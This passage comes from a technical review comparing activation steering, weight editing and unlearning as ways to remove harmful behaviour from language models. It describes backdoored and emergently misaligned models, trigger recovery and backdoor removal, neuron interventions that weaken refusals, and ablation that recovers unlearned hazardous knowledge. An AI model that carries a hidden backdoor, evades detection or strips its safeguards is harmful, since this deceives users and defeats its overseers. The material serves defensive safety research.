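| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| | Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| | Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

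The Qwen rows give the clearest comparison, because steering and the edit both left accuracy at 76.0% and the edit produced far more refusals. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the edit reduced accuracy by almost a third. Steering at strength 1.5 reduced it nearly as much but increased refusals much less, so the edit is the better choice if the developer can accept that loss. A developer who can accept losing only a few points would have to choose steering at strength 1.0, because Sun and colleagues give no result for a gentler edit of this model.

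A model can also raise its refusal score by refusing everything. The test for this used about 1,000 harmless prompts that look borderline. The unedited 7-billion-parameter Llama model already refused 60.1% of them, and the edited one refused 66.4%. This allowed a second matched comparison, this time with damage measured by needless refusals. Steering that caused about as many of them (65.8%) stopped only 60.5% of the harmful requests, while the edit stopped 88.1%.

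The reason may be that the edit could reach the right components. The best edits for refusals and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed many neurons spread over many layers. Steering at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning. The compression vector of Azizi and colleagues didn't shorten it either, although it had shortened solutions by up to two-thirds in their own tests. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt the vector for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, answers to the MATH-500 problems averaged 6,715 tokens, compared with 6,675 without it and 4,045 with the edit. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the method's KL divergence budget, which allowed only very weak steering in this model.

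A change stored in the weights can still have little effect. Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, to change one MLP layer, and it raised refusals only from 49.9% to 50.3%. The steering of selected units in the table multiplies chosen activations by a constant. A developer could get the same result by multiplying the corresponding weights, so the comparison between this steering and editing is between two ways of choosing components and strengths. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the effect of editing as opposed to steering.

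### An edit against orders to lie

In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to make models answer truthfully even when the prompt ordered them to lie. They wrote pairs of prompts that asked for a false answer and a true answer to the same question, such as the capital of France. They then ran both sets through the model and recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was. The weight Wᵢⱼ, which multiplies input j, gets the score

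sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · (v·nⱼ(false) − (1 − v)·nⱼ(true))

where nⱼ is the average activity of input j on one set of prompts. They set v so that the score is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a false answer. The edit multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by 1 + α, so α = −1 deletes them and anything lower reverses their sign. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of the weights had positive scores, and editing those alone worked as well as editing the full 4%.

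Deleting weights accounted for nearly all of the edit's effect. When no weights could be reversed, the models answered honestly 84.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% when reversal was allowed. This is better evidence that the edit hit something necessary for lying than an effect that appears only when a component is reversed. As a control, deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of roughly similar size barely changed how often the models lied.

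The main test used a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, that ordered it to deceive the user. An answer counted as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly. Each method ran at the setting that had worked best on separate questions without raising perplexity by 15% or more:

| Model | No intervention | Prompt asking for honesty | Steering, one layer | Steering, several layers | Edit |
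|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 65.9% | 87.0% | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69.8% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.2% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50.4% | 61.1% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 94.7% |

The edit outperformed both kinds of steering on every model, though on Llama its lead over single-layer steering was well within the noise. It also did more damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 3.4 points with the edit and 1.8 with single-layer steering. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 6.2 and 2.0 points respectively.

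To test whether the edit was trading ability for honesty, the researchers chose every method's setting again, allowing only settings that lowered the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, by no more than 2 points. The edit's average lead over the best alternative was then 7.7 points, slightly more than the 6.6 without the limit. They didn't repeat this with a limit on IFEval losses, which were three times as large for the edit as for steering, so the comparison doesn't control for losses in instruction following.

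The prompts used to build each method are a bigger problem. For each model, the researchers could choose from five sets of prompts for the edit, some of which asked for false answers as part of a story or as an honest mistake. They built the steering vectors only from direct orders to lie. An edit built from those same direct orders averaged 76.3% across the five models, slightly below single-layer steering at 78.3%. Much of the edit's lead in the table therefore comes from better prompts, which the researchers never tried with steering. They also searched 30 settings for the edit and 15 for steering, before some later additions.

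### Prompt formats the interventions were not built from

A second experiment by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues is fairer on this point because it used the same 200 pairs of prompts to build both methods. They wrote general-knowledge questions in seven formats. For example, the instruction to lie could appear in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document, and the answer could be a single word or a paragraph. They built each intervention from one format and tested it on the others.

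On single-turn formats that had played no part in building it, the edit gave honest answers 95.8% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for single-layer steering. Much of this gap comes from Llama:

| Model | No intervention | Steering, one layer | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9% | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 63.5% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.6% |

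Without Llama, the averages are 95.4% and 90.1%. The edit was also more dependable in the worst case. When each model is scored on its worst pair of building and testing formats, the average is 87.9% for the edit and 54.8% for steering. These worst-case scores may matter more than the overall averages, because a developer can't foresee every way someone will phrase a harmful order.

Multi-turn conversations, in which the user asked again after the model had given a false answer, were harder. The edit raised Llama's share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% and Qwen's from 60.7% to 86.5%, but Phi's fell slightly and Falcon's dropped from 58.4% to 51.3%. Steering helped on three of the models but hurt on Falcon.

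The steering in this experiment acted on one layer, chosen earlier for a different test, while the edit covered the whole network. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the effect of working on weights from that of working on many layers. They also tried removing the steering direction from every layer's output at run time. This was less effective than either main method and made Falcon less honest. Ablation in the weights can reproduce ablation at run time exactly, so making the same change in the weights would not have improved the results.

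The edit is also narrower than honesty in general, because it had no effect when a prompt made lying attractive without ordering it. The relevant weights seem to act while the model reads the order, before it writes an answer, so the edit probably weakens obedience to a certain kind of instruction. As a result, the edited versions of four models complied 8 to 29 points less often with 150 legitimate requests for false statements, such as lines for a fictional character who believes something untrue. When they didn't comply, they usually corrected the false claim instead of refusing. Steering reduced compliance by 33 points on Llama, more than the edit did, but by at most 4 points on the other models.

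The same procedure, applied to orders to give sexist answers, lowered the rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% on average. Steering lowered it only to 50.9%. A system prompt asking for fair answers lowered it to 30.2%, and combining this prompt with the edit lowered it to 11.9%. The test had only 116 questions, but the results for the edit and steering differed by far more than a few questions.

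In larger models, prompting was often the strongest alternative to the edit. The edit's effect grew with model size, reaching a gain of 75.5 points on Qwen2.5-32B, but the alternatives also improved. On OLMo-2 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, a system prompt asking for honesty outperformed the edit by 9 to 17 points. The researchers conclude that the case for using their edit in larger models depends on situations where someone other than the operator writes the prompt.

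### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

In both of these edits, activations determine which weights to change. A developer can also find a change by training. *Editing models with task arithmetic* fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The result, called a task vector, has one number for every weight. Adding it to the original model strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it is supposed to weaken it.

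A task vector contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning. If the examples of a harmful behaviour were also short and informal, the vector will include those habits as well. Fine-tuning two copies on contrasting behaviours is a way to cancel them out. Suppose both copies start from the weights W and learn the same habits c, but one also learns a change b and the other learns its opposite:

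W₊ = W + c + b

W₋ = W + c − b

W₊ − W₋ = 2b

Subtracting one trained model's weights from the other's cancels the starting weights and the habits the two models share. The developer then adds a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights, with the sign that weakens the harmful behaviour. The cancellation is only approximate, because two rounds of training never produce exactly the same habits and changes to different weights interact.

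In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues control writing style by taking the difference between the weights of models trained on contrasting styles and adding it to a base model. They scale the difference to adjust how marked the style is. This is steering applied to weights, and like ordinary steering it can work by strengthening a competing mechanism. Subtracting a learned change does not necessarily remove mechanisms the original model already had.

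Weight changes learned in training can also improve run-time steering. *First-Order Steering* converts them into steering vectors, which controlled single behaviours and combinations of behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods did. Combinations have been difficult for steering, whereas researchers can merge several fine-tuned changes with good accuracy. Steer2Edit works in the opposite direction, from activations to weights, and also helped. How a developer finds a change may therefore matter as much as whether they apply it to the weights or the activations.

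### Switching off a few neurons

Neurons allow another direct comparison, because a developer can switch one off at run time or in the weights with the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of well-chosen neurons steer about as well as vectors from trained methods. Ablation can test whether removing such neurons also works.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared neuron-level intervention with steering on refusals, in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The test weakens a safeguard instead of removing a harmful mechanism, but it gives evidence about how much each method damages the model. Intervening on fewer than 0.1% of MLP activations reduced refusal rates by over 50% in every architecture tested, and the output stayed coherent. Steering the residual stream tended to degrade the text. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a summary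 by the same team, reports that MMLU scores didn't change at any intervention strength.

Amplifying the same neurons still made the output worse, and the team doesn't know why. Amplification may push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, while switching a neuron off puts it in a state it is often in anyway. If that is right, removing a behaviour should generally damage the output less than adding one, and comparisons that only test adding will make both methods look worse than they are.

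MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it can miss damage to longer answers. Also, a neuron that responds differently to two kinds of prompt may not cause the behaviour. In models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, the same search found neurons with similar differences in activation, but intervening on them had no effect on behaviour. A developer therefore has to test the deletion itself rather than rely on the activation difference that suggested it.

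### How reliable steering is

If an edit outperforms steering on one model, that may be because the steering vector worked poorly on that model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that steering success varies greatly between behaviours. Some concepts are "anti-steerable": adding the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Larger models aren't necessarily easier to steer, and a trait can be easier to increase than to decrease, or the reverse. A vector that adds a behaviour may therefore be much less useful for suppressing it.

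Even when steering works, the effect may not be specific to the chosen direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the vector for the task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the vector for the task scored 0.54, but three vectors that should have been irrelevant scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Only a random direction was clearly weaker, at 0.18. Comparing the Qwen vector only with a random one would therefore have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to that vector.

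The same work changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them. Part of the effect stayed with the old label, so the vector was partly promoting a particular word.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It asks a model to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o marks each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the three marks combine as a harmonic mean:

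score = 3 / (1/instruction + 1/concept + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero. Steering that forces baseball into every sentence but destroys the text's fluency therefore scores zero. Wu and colleagues found that prompting was much more effective than the other approaches, and that even simple methods beat sparse-autoencoder features.

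Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was partly unfair to the features because it relied on automatically written labels and used one strength for every feature. They instead labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, dropped features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and chose a separate strength for each of the rest. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, features then steered almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning, but not as well as a prompt. Since they kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, the result shows that some good features exist but doesn't establish that a developer will find one for the behaviour they need to change.

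AxBench has limited relevance to removal, because it measures how well a method adds a concept. Prompting is also an awkward baseline for safety. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, these models were trained to follow instructions. Prompts therefore work well for the operator, but equally well for someone who wants the opposite behaviour.

Persona vectors apply steering to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure starts from a written description of the trait, generates responses with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets. The developer keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting this vector at run time can suppress a trait that the model learned during fine-tuning.

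*Playing Devil's Advocate*, a 2026 follow-up, suggests that steering can reduce sycophancy by making a model more critical in general, without identifying or targeting the mechanism behind it. The paper steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that weren't built with sycophancy in mind. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but that is a very small test, and the paper didn't measure the effect on general ability.

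Other papers study the damage that steering does. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines steering inside attention blocks, where a vector can change which earlier tokens the model attends to. It traces the loss of ability to this change in attention and proposes a way to reduce it, so at least some of the damage comes from the particular method. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict, before any steering, which other behaviours a vector will change and in which direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a narrow intervention makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

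### Choosing between steering and an edit

On present evidence, a selective edit spread over many layers usually works better than a fixed steering vector, often with the same damage to the abilities the researchers measured. Most of that evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. It is also unclear how much of the advantage would remain against equally selective steering. Neither Steer2Edit nor the edit against lying was compared with the trained contextual steering of Hsu and colleagues, which changes its strength from token to token. A developer whose steering vector does too much damage should therefore try other layers, lower strengths and context-dependent steering before concluding that an edit is necessary.

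Steering is the better choice when the right amount of intervention varies. A service for novelists needs to write characters who lie, so an operator might steer against falsehoods for most customers and turn the steering off for the novelists. With an edit, the operator would have to keep both an edited and an unedited copy of the model. Steering is also useful during testing or in an emergency, because the operator can adjust or withdraw it immediately. If the operator controls the system prompt, a prompt is worth trying first, because prompting has outperformed both methods in several of these tests and takes almost no effort.

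An edit makes more sense when the developer doesn't control how the model runs. The edit remains even if the customer writes the system prompt or runs the model on software that leaves out the steering vector. Because the developer has to set the edit's strength in advance, it needs wider testing than an adjustable vector, including tests of legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also assume that an adversary can't modify or replace the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can do both, so for downloadable models, scoring well in a comparison with steering is no evidence that the edit will last.

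## Backdoors and misalignment acquired in fine-tuning

Harmful behaviour should be easiest to remove when the model learned it late in training. If a model behaved well before it was fine-tuned on bad data, the fault came from a limited change to the weights, and the developer may still have the earlier version. Reverting to that version would remove the fault but also everything useful the model learned from fine-tuning, so developers hope to remove only the fault.

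### Models with a known fault

A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by adding a small number of doctored examples to the training data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can survive standard safety training.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on bad examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on many others, without any trigger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts its discovery by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in response to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared,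 so the effect apparently depended on the intent behind the code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early usually avoided it and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Some smaller models become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice, and most repair experiments use these models.

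Researchers call models that they have deliberately given faults "model organisms". They know what the fault is, what triggers it and how the model behaved before, so they can tell whether a repair worked. But such faults may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The differences were enough to reveal the subject of the training. A fault that a model picked up during long and varied training may be much harder to find.

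### Repairs that use the earlier model

An exploratory study from August 2026 repaired a fine-tuned model by borrowing activations from the model it came from. The damaged model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an adapter trained on bad medical advice. The study ran both models on each question and overwrote some of the damaged model's activations with the original's. To find out which ones to copy, it divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, and then:

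1. ranked these 1,008 units by how much the adapter had changed them, and kept the top 200;
2. copied each unit alone, and kept those that clearly moved multiple-choice medical answers towards the safe option;
3. checked the remaining units on unrelated science questions;
4. combined them one at a time, keeping a unit only if the medical score improved and the science score held up.

The search ended with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A separate model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which method had produced them:

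| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Damaged model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads almost fully repaired the model. Removing the average difference between the two models' activations, a single direction, left half the answers unsafe. Putting three good answers in the prompt worked better than removing that direction and required no access to the model's internals.

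These numbers are small and come from one training run per model and one automatic judge. On a similarly damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model, but only with a looser setting, because the first one had rejected nearly every unit. In the Qwen model, copying the heads also shifted the scores on science questions far more than copying 17 random units did, so part of the medical improvement may be a general effect.

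The repair is a form of steering because it requires running both models side by side. The study didn't build a permanent version, and copying the 17 heads' weights might not have the same effect, since a head's output also depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Weight changes were also a poor way to identify the right units, because how much the adapter had changed a unit was almost unrelated to how much that unit affected the behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.167).

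*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put the outputs of fine-tuned attention heads into the original model to measure how far each head pushed it towards misalignment. When the heads were ranked by this effect, three of the top five positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. A developer could reasonably start with those heads, though the ranking doesn't show that deleting them would repair the model.

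Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They used this to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour in models with backdoors and in models with emergent misalignment. The comparison also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours without being told what to look for.

Researchers have found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. A neuron's old function therefore gives an auditor a clue to the new behaviour. But zeroing a reused neuron also removes its old function, which makes deletion less attractive. Restoring the neuron's old weights would avoid that, but only a developer with the base model can do it.

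### A disposition that was already there

Emergent misalignment also seems to reuse something the model had before the bad fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The main differences in the activations gave a small set of "persona" directions. When Nadaf added these directions to the model, which had no bad fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

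Ablating the persona directions at run time in an already misaligned model eliminated about 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval: 17% to 52%). As in the medical study, ablating a few directions only partially repaired the model.

Three permanent edits did worse. In one, Nadaf subtracted the part of fine-tuning's weight change that lay along the persona directions. This part was only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it didn't reduce the misalignment. In another, Nadaf removed the directions from matrices that write to the residual stream, then added them back from outside at increasing strength. Nadaf reasons that if the disposition were gone, bringing it back should take more strength, but the edited model responded at the same strength as the unedited one.

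Nadaf proposes this as a general test of whether an edit removes a disposition or only suppresses it. The test may be too strict, because the model without any bad fine-tuning also became misaligned when Nadaf added the directions. A perfectly restored model would presumably fail too. The three edits also relied on the same set of directions, so these results don't rule out a better edit. Nadaf measured the edits' effects by the probabilities of prewritten answers, not by what the models wrote.

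Some evidence suggests that changing weights can help. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting selected weights before fine-tuning a model on harmful data reduced emergent misalignment, though this prevents the fault rather than repairing it. Deleting weights chosen using one kind of bad data often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind, which suggests that different kinds of bad data act through some of the same weights.

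Changing the training data is no more certain to work. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an attempt to change seven behaviours of the model OLMo 3 by removing the training documents that seemed most responsible for them. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing random documents.

A repair can also leave the misalignment in place under particular conditions. When Nadaf gave the model with the edited matrices a prompt designed as a trigger, its preference for misaligned answers rose again, although he tried this at only one strength. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common repairs can hide emergent misalignment in the same way. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts might approve a model that in effect has a backdoor.

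### Repairs that use the trigger

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can find a direction for the backdoor by comparing the model's activations on prompts with and without the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) removed such a direction from the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that answered "You are stupid!" whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The share of triggered prompts that produced this response fell from nearly 100% to 5.5%. But the model's rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions behind refusals.

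Their method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions. If b is the backdoor direction and u is the part of b that lies outside those four, the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (u · u)

The edited matrix writes nothing along b, as with ordinary ablation. But the edit subtracts along u, which has no component along the refusal directions, so the matrix's output along those directions doesn't change.

The earlier two-number example shows the difference. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the matrix write (2, 1), and suppose the first number represents refusal. Then u = (0, 0.8), and the edit gives (2, −1.5). The component along b is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the refusal value is still 2. Ordinary ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the refusal value from 2 to 0.8. However, the edit changes the second number more than ordinary ablation does, and this change grows as the backdoor and refusal directions get closer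 together.

NEEDLE applies the edit layer by layer from layer 12 to layer 34 and corrects any remaining drift in refusal as it goes. For the "You are stupid!" backdoor, this cut the increase in harmful answers from 14 points to 5.8. Kim and colleagues tested it on six backdoors in each of two models:

| Method | Attack success, Gemma-3-4B | Attack success, Qwen3-4B | KL divergence on ordinary prompts |
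|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.54–0.57 |
| The same, with the trigger added to the prompts | 29.4% | 29.6% | 0.50–0.55 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.03–0.11 |

The low KL divergence is good evidence that the edit changed ordinary behaviour much less than fine-tuning did. NEEDLE's advantage in reducing attack success is less clear. Fine-tuning with the trigger left success rates of 0–1% on the four backdoors that produced insults or refusals, and it beat NEEDLE in seven of the eight comparisons on those backdoors. It failed on the two backdoors that insert a secret key into code, leaving success rates of 84–92%, whereas NEEDLE reduced them to zero. But for those two, Kim and colleagues built NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts and used general prompts for fine-tuning, which might also have worked better with coding prompts.

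### When nobody knows the trigger

The people who most need to repair a model often don't know what triggers its backdoor, or whether it has one. Harabor and colleagues had in mind someone who downloads one of the thousands of "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so finding a difference doesn't show whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

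In November 2026, researchers tried to disable backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. One direction they used came from six general questions in an Anthropic post about detecting sleeper agents, so finding it required no knowledge of the trigger. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, so a direction that helps to detect a backdoor may not help to disable it. They found no single setting that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left those models usable. Steering along a direction derived from the trigger was more effective, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

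Investigators can sometimes recover a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the doctored examples they were trained on, and an investigator can extract those examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that uses this tendency. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered the trigger token from the weight change made by fine-tuning. A rank-one edit built from that token removed the backdoor, while every alternative the researchers tried failed.

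This second method works best with a good clean model for comparison. Compared with a twin trained in the same way but without the backdoor, the trigger token "Zen" ranked second among all candidates in each of three runs. With only the base model for comparison, it ranked 20th, 168th and 250th. Someone who downloads a model might have the base version but is unlikely to have a twin.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of search techniques on a benchmark and found that some could flag a tampered model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. According to *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the benchmark includes prompts rewritten in exaggerated Gen Z slang as a trigger, so there may be no special word to find. It also includes backdoors trained to produce the same activations as a clean model on triggered prompts, which are a particular problem for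 any repair that starts by subtracting activations.

Another option is to train away a known backdoor and hope that the unknown one disappears too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words, in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the model's output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. Twenty training steps, with about 200 triggered samples in total, were enough.

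In Llama-3.1-8B, training away the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on web text without triggers did not, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression. The same transfer occurred between French and German backdoors that the developers of the Gaperon models had planted during pretraining. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor.

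Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and MLP block. A removal tended to suppress another backdoor when its changes resembled those from removing that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the mismatch in these changes and the remaining attack success averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. This comparison helps explain the transfer, but it can't be used to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because it requires first removing that backdoor directly.

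Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could use this effect by planting their own backdoors and then training them away, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. The main weakness is that all the triggers the researchers inserted had the same form. The models may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words, which would do nothing against a trigger such as slang. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to resist this kind of transfer.

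### Why a lower attack success rate can mislead

A drop in the attack success rate shows that the model has stopped giving the attacker's response, but not that it gives good answers again. One reproduction of published removal methods used models that replied "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Switching off 32 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat appeared to lower the attack success rate from 99.6% to 65.2%, but 58 of the 256 answers were variations such as "We are sorry". The rate was still about 99% when every refusal was counted.

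A better measure asks how many of the good answers have returned:

remaining effect = 1 − (good answers after the repair) / (good answers expected without the trigger)

Subtracting a backdoor vector at one layer looked much more successful by the usual measure than by this one:

| Model | Apparent reduction in attack success | Reduction when counting good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 46% |
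| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 28% |

The usual measure also favoured the wrong layer in the Llama model. It favoured layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were a slightly different refusal, although layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Similarly, none of NEEDLE's five main measures covers the quality of the answers to triggered prompts.

Effects on ordinary prompts, those without the trigger, need to be checked just as carefully. In the reproduction, by the time switching off attention heads began to help with triggered prompts, it was also spoiling answers to ordinary ones. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

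Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate an effect. The August study added the direction from its bad-medical-advice model to the healthy model. The healthy model's multiple-choice preference for safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, as if the fault had fully transferred, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe. Before the change, 14 were safe, and with a random direction of the same size, 12 were.

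## Testing whether forgotten knowledge is gone or hidden

Knowledge is easier to test for than a disposition such as misalignment. A factual question has a right answer, researchers can ask it in many ways, and a model that doesn't know the answer should do no better than chance. Researchers have therefore measured the gap between suppression and removal most closely in work on unlearning.

Many of these tests use questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The benchmark was designed for the case of a company that keeps its weights private and wants to stop customers from extracting such knowledge through prompts or its fine-tuning service. In early results, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper, unlearning cut scores on the benchmark to the level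 of guessing and left scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, almost unchanged. The summary also reported that unlearning defeated jailbreaks that had easily extracted the knowledge from the original model.

Even a genuine loss of these facts has limited value. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, so a model that has lost every fact in the questions could still help an attacker. The way unlearning works also gives reasons to doubt that the loss is genuine.

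### Scrambling the activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, for "representation misdirection for unlearning". The developer supplies some text on the subject to forget and some on other subjects, picks one layer, and chooses a random direction u of length 1 and a large number c. If a is the original model's activation at that layer and a′ is the retrained model's, training minimises

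‖a′ − c·u‖² on text to forget + α · ‖a′ − a‖² on text to keep

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector and α sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pulls every activation on the unwanted subject towards the same large, meaningless vector. The second keeps activations on other text where they were. The later layers then receive junk whenever the unwanted subject comes up, and the model writes gibberish.

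No term in this formula rewards erasing knowledge. The published code changes only the matrices that MLP neurons write with, so neurons that respond to hazardous text learn to write along u. This is much like the earlier edits to neuron columns, which store a steering vector in the weights and let the context switch it on, except that RMU finds its edit by training instead of computing it from a formula.

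If RMU works by adding a direction, directional ablation should undo part of it. Researchers tested this in 2024 on a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They compared its activations on hazardous prompts with the original model's and found one junk direction for each subject. Removing both directions made the model's answers coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. For example, if unlearning had cut a score from 60% to 30%, recovering 71% of the loss would bring it back to about 51%.

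The repaired model wrote fluently, but its answers still differed from the original's, so some knowledge may be gone. The researchers suggested that neurons trained to output junk no longer output what they used to, but their attempts to check this were inconclusive. The missing knowledge could also be hidden in a way that removing two directions doesn't reverse.

### Pushing down the probability of the text

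Gradient ascent changes a model's weights to raise its loss on a text, the reverse of ordinary training. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives that text. Because the loss has no upper limit, the process has no natural stopping point, and continuing it damages the rest of the model. Developers usually add ordinary training on text they want to keep. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes this combination as very common.

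Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade as it succeeds. It compares P with P₀, the probability that the model gave the same text before unlearning, and minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

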